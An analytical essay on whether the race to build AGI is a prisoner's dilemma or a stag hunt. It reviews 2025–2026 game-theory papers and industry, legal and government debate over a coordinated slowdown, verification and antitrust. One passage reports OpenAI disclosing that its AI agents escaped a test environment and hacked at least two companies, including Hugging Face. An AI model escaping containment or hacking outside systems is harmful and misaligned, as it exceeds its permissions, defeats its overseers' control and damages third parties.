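In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the case for racing to build AGI (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field) assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They reject this ranking because racing adds several separate risks of catastrophe, and because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent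 that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and note that a country can influence its opponent's choice. Their view of the game is therefore closer to a stag hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for pausing to serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states can each pause or race to superintelligence. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if some benefits spill over. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by C, but a winner that paused causes no disaster. Racing against a rival that pauses makes a state more likely to win, especially if there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes.

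Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). Their formulas then give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

A C of 1.6 means that the gap in value between losing and a disaster is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. A government that considers domination by its rival as bad as a disaster has a C of 0, so it races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

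When one state is far ahead, the two may want different things. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever the other state does. The other state races regardless, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning, so promises to cooperate would not help.

The 15% figure is a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked researchers for the odds of very bad outcomes from AI, not how much racing raises those odds compared with pausing. They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and government summits. These are evidence that people are worried, but not that any government's C is above 1.6. The papers that favor a stag hunt are also not entirely independent. Dung co-wrote two of them, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated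 with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players rush to deploy AGI however large the catastrophe they all risk. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player 200. The player who deploys first expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. The other gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, and expects −100. Each player is therefore better off by 40 if they deploy first. If the disaster costs each player 2,000 instead, they expect −960 and −1,000, and the difference is still 40.

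The harm from the disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting therefore doesn't make anyone safer. The players compare going first only with going second, not with an outcome in which neither deploys and both get 0.

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits survives, so a more damaging war does deter a first strike. With the numbers above, a country would strike only for a prize worth more than 220. In an earlier model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, cooperation can be stable. Tan acknowledges that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while the players in Tan's model are already racing.

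In the worked example, Tan's assumption means that one racer is as dangerous as two. If the chance of disaster is 60% either way, a company whose rival races gets 0.6 by racing and 0.2 by pacing. But if its rival paces, it gets 2 by pacing and 1.2 by racing, so the game is still a stag hunt. Tan explains why it is hard to leave a race that has already started, but doesn't show that a race is the only stable outcome.

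Tan's point about overconfidence is more troubling, because it implies that a bigger catastrophe can make a player more eager to go first. If a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first seems to reduce the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 if a disaster means a loss of 200, and 200 if it means a loss of 2,000. Both players can believe their own AI is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

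### When racing and pacing are both stable

Unlike Tan's players, companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment. Safety, which includes alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed slower than the firms' maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. There is no risk if both firms pace, meaning they stay level with safety. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

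Suppose a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5 when both race than when both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up growth of 2 × ½ = 1. The values 0.5 and 1 divide the possible "effective" (averaged) hazard rates into three regions.

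Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they have no coordination problem. Their racing may still be a serious problem for the public, since the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

When the hazard rate is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At a rate of 0.9, two firms that start level with each other and with safety get 0.40 each by pacing and 0.34 by racing, measured relative to their initial profits. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens has no reason to slow down. If the firms are level, the rival will get ahead of safety. A firm with a small lead can gain a short safe period by pacing while its rival catches up, but it loses the lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, that firm gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448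 by racing. Pacing can last if both firms expect any departure from it to start a race, much as conditional cooperation can last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't, because a leader gains from even a brief safe period. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, but racing and pacing can both be equilibria even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

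How soon each firm finds out what the other is doing also matters. When firms hide new models until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing can therefore fail if the delay is too long, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track progress inside the companies. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close only gives those teams a reason to cut corners, whereas firms that can respond can use the same knowledge to deter cheating.

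### How much faster competition makes the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three labs. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. When the labs race, they use 50%, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their combined payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

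Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. This advantage disappears if all the labs speed up equally. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each lab bears only a third of the losses that its extra speed may cause the three of them.

Removing the contest alone would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, and removing the externality alone would lower it to 33%. The two effects multiply, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which one Gan removes first. The result also changes if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

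| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the reduction, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If only one lab adopted the 0.06% share, the other two would cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. In this respect Gan's labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. But each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a cheat as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Much of the disagreement about which game this is stems from different assumptions about whether the players can see and respond to each other's moves in time.

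These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50% on research, which helps make the contest look important. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would not choose 50% at any strength of contest.

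### The numbers nobody has

The answer depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. Gan uses 75% and 25%, Roussel and colleagues use 15%, and Grace chose 50% for the sake of argument. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. It is even harder to estimate how much the danger would fall if one of two racers slowed down, although this is what separates Tan's conclusion from the others. Models also cannot determine whether a government would consider defeat by a rival better or worse than a catastrophe.

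Players act on their own estimates of the danger, and if these differ, one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one company in the worked example believes that the chances of disaster are 40% with one racer and 60% with two, while its rival believes they are 10% and 20%. The rival races whatever the other company does. The more worried company then races too, because by its own estimates it gets 0.6 by racing and 0.3 by pacing.

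The race can start even if neither company is an optimist. Suppose both believe the 40% and 60% figures, but neither knows what the other believes. Each will pace only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. If each thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other is an optimist, both will race, even though they agree about the danger and would both prefer to pace.

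## Slowing AI development as a coordination problem

Two worried companies may race because neither knows that the other is worried. In 2026, leaders and employees of the big American AI companies said publicly that they were worried, and many of them described the continuing race as a coordination problem in the broad sense. No single document contains their whole case for a coordinated slowdown, but it rests on five premises:

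1. Every developer would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.
2. No developer can afford to slow down alone.
3. Developers therefore need a joint commitment.
4. Each must be able to verify that the others are keeping it.
5. The commitment must be lawful.

### What the companies offered

The first statement came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might soon be able to design and build its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if developers could check on one another and others at or near the frontier (the most capable models) verifiably did the same.

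This resembles an assurance contract because Anthropic would give up nothing unless others joined. But an assurance contract names an action and a threshold, and rivals have no such terms to sign. Favaro and Clark only noted that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They also described what Anthropic "expects" to do, which is weaker than a promise.

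In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet call for one. The statement had 1,171 signatories on July 29 and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

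John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The two worried companies lack common knowledge. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so none of these companies can easily assume that its rivals see no danger. But the signatories signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

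*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

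At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced some measures that Anthropic would take by itself, which Michael Parekh lists in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). When Anthropic trains a model more capable than any before it, it will wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. It has put off training its next model from November until at least January, is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

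Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose the benefits, and believes that AI can be built safely. His position is hard to reconcile with what Favaro and Clark wrote in June, that they wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

### Does every developer want to slow down?

Connor Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay. Agreeing required little of them. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he didn't think Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication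 scholar Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. OpenAI did put off its own share sale while it worked on safety, which is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a statement of agreement, because the delay required a sacrifice.

A joint slowdown would keep a company's rivals from overtaking it, but investors who had paid for rapid growth might still lose money. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay.

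A failure to pause can look like a coordination problem when developers simply had no interest in pausing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop their largest training runs for six months, and none did. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) says none stopped because none could be confident that the others would follow. But Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models by studying ones that weak. If he already thought so in 2023, Anthropic might have kept training even if every rival had promised to stop.

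Many people outside the companies don't want a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes most of the sincere disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve and what it will be able to do. He lists three objections to a pause: that coordination is too hard, that the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and that AI won't become powerful enough to need one. Only the first is about coordination, because someone who holds either of the others would reject a pause even if everyone were certain to obey it. Only evidence or a change of values could change their mind.

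Supporters also disagree with each other. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who also signed, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, then revised this to 85 after the November essay. Häggström himself wants the car to stop. Even if all of them prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, as the first premise requires, they still have to bargain over which slowdown to adopt.

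### Can a company afford to slow down alone?

Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and Martin thinks the companies see it similarly, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would solve a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. Favaro and Clark describe both games. They expect Anthropic to slow down if others do, but call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever keeps going could inherit the lead.

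The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that "we are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". He thinks the danger is great enough that nobody at a frontier company should be working on capabilities, whatever the others do. Irving acknowledges that this depends on the size of the risk, and a company that thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably disagree. He also says that if one company stops, it becomes easier for the next to stop, but that depends on how rivals respond, which nobody has tested.

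Other critics think talk of coordination gives the companies an excuse. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted their earlier promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its scaling outran its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI each said they would stop development if their AI became too dangerous and they couldn't make it safe. None of the passages he quoted makes an exception for what competitors are doing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether building a dangerous technology more safely than the competition can be moral, but argues that anyone who does so must do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

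Amodei answers that leads are short and worth keeping. He says the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. He also thinks a leading company has more power to pull the others toward good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top", though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Favaro and Clark had argued in June that a company pausing by itself would change who was in front but wouldn't give governments and the public a process for deciding what to do.

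Anthropic's measures show that the second premise is too strong as stated. A six-week delay could erase almost half of a three-month lead, yet Anthropic accepted such a delay. According to Parekh, its shares rose by about 8% on the day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost. OpenAI had also paused training after the Hugging Face breach. Companies can evidently slow down a little on their own, and the dispute is over how much.

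Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve its successors, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic will wait on its own. The gap roughly measures how much of the slowdown he thinks depends on other companies. Häggström objects that even if the point of no return were six model generations away, the voluntary wait would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally.

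### The rationalists' dispute over stopping

The same question divided LessWrong in the autumn. In the essay *Against SURA*, Alexander criticized the view that careful companies, employees and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" even if everyone else keeps racing. He supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects it to fail. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the careful companies get ahead, use their lead to make AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. If those companies stopped, they would give up the lead.

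In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that Plan C is functionally the same as the cruder argument that the good guys must accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. Each company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they race each other.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its capabilities research on terms that suit it, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. Like Skyrms's conditional cooperators, the company risks only a limited loss. Irving also denies that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than an actual pause. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behavior, which companies tend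 not to do. If he is right, Anthropic's offer in June may be less useful than it looks.

Mowshowitz, a member of the same community, takes a position between them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he accepts that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so the fallback matters. But he thinks reasonable unilateral stops and public resignations would help both plans. In August he wasn't ready to agree with Irving that stopping alone was already rational, though he was much less confident about this than two weeks earlier.

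He credits Anthropic with taking some bold stands at substantial cost, but writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects to the Race to the Top on the grounds that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run it, which leads others to race too. He calls the "top" that Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

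### Who should set the pace?

Someone has to write any joint commitment between developers, and Karpf's main complaint about the September essay is that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Members of a cartel may also gain from a joint commitment, so an agreement between rivals on a pace doesn't show that the pace is right for anyone else.

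In a June report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI had similarly argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules.

Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf. They would let government or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with leaving states free to act, and with Amodei's view that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. But an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill.

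A law that penalized racing would also change the problem, because companies would have to trust the regulator instead of one another. Similarly, the fish farmers don't have to trust Mike once the lake has a king.

### Who would check?

Favaro and Clark think a pause in AI is much harder to verify than most arms agreements. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses general-purpose equipment. Governments did learn to verify treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but this took decades.

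For companies, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops and would report on training as well as on finished models. He suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

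Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk do, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

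How much power evaluators need depends on their purpose. They must be able to stop a reckless company if they are meant to restrain it, but to reassure its rivals they only need to find out what the company is doing and be believed. Even weak evaluators might therefore help in a stag hunt, though rivals will not believe them if they depend on the company they are watching.

None of this would reassure the Chinese government about American companies, or the American government about Chinese ones. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, and compares it to Cold War treaties that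 capped the number of missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack.

A group of researchers led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday proposes checking the hardware instead. Under their plan, which Justin Weinberg (2026) describes in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Over time, most of the existing training chips would go out of use. Chip production should be harder to hide than a training run, and the group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible. The plan is a solution to a stag hunt, but the group takes for granted that governments are in one, meaning that world leaders would want to pause if they were confident that others were pausing or that they would catch cheats soon enough.

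### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making the kind of deal a slowdown needs. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their purpose. These include agreements among competitors to limit output, and a pact to stop developing AI models looks a lot like one.

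He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A formal pact carries the most risk. Notification, verification and penalties make a pact effective, but they are also evidence that the companies have made one, so satisfying the fourth premise makes the fifth harder to satisfy.

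Arguing that the pact is for safety might not help. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit over an AI slowdown on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay and before there was any pact. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed with one another, not just that they said similar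 things. But if common knowledge requires executives to state their intentions publicly, even a weak lawsuit may discourage them from doing so.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an exemption before working on safety, and no company needs one for work it does alone. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He wants regulators to say when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because they would then be obeying a law and not conspiring.

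### What governments had agreed by December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

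The Accord is therefore a joint commitment, and the auditors could begin verification. But the measures with deadlines concern how companies manage risk, not how fast they develop AI, so a company could meet all of them and keep racing. The Accord is also voluntary, so it doesn't give companies the legal mandate that Felstead recommends.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded. Such a channel can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but neither side learns from it what the other is training. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent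 said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.
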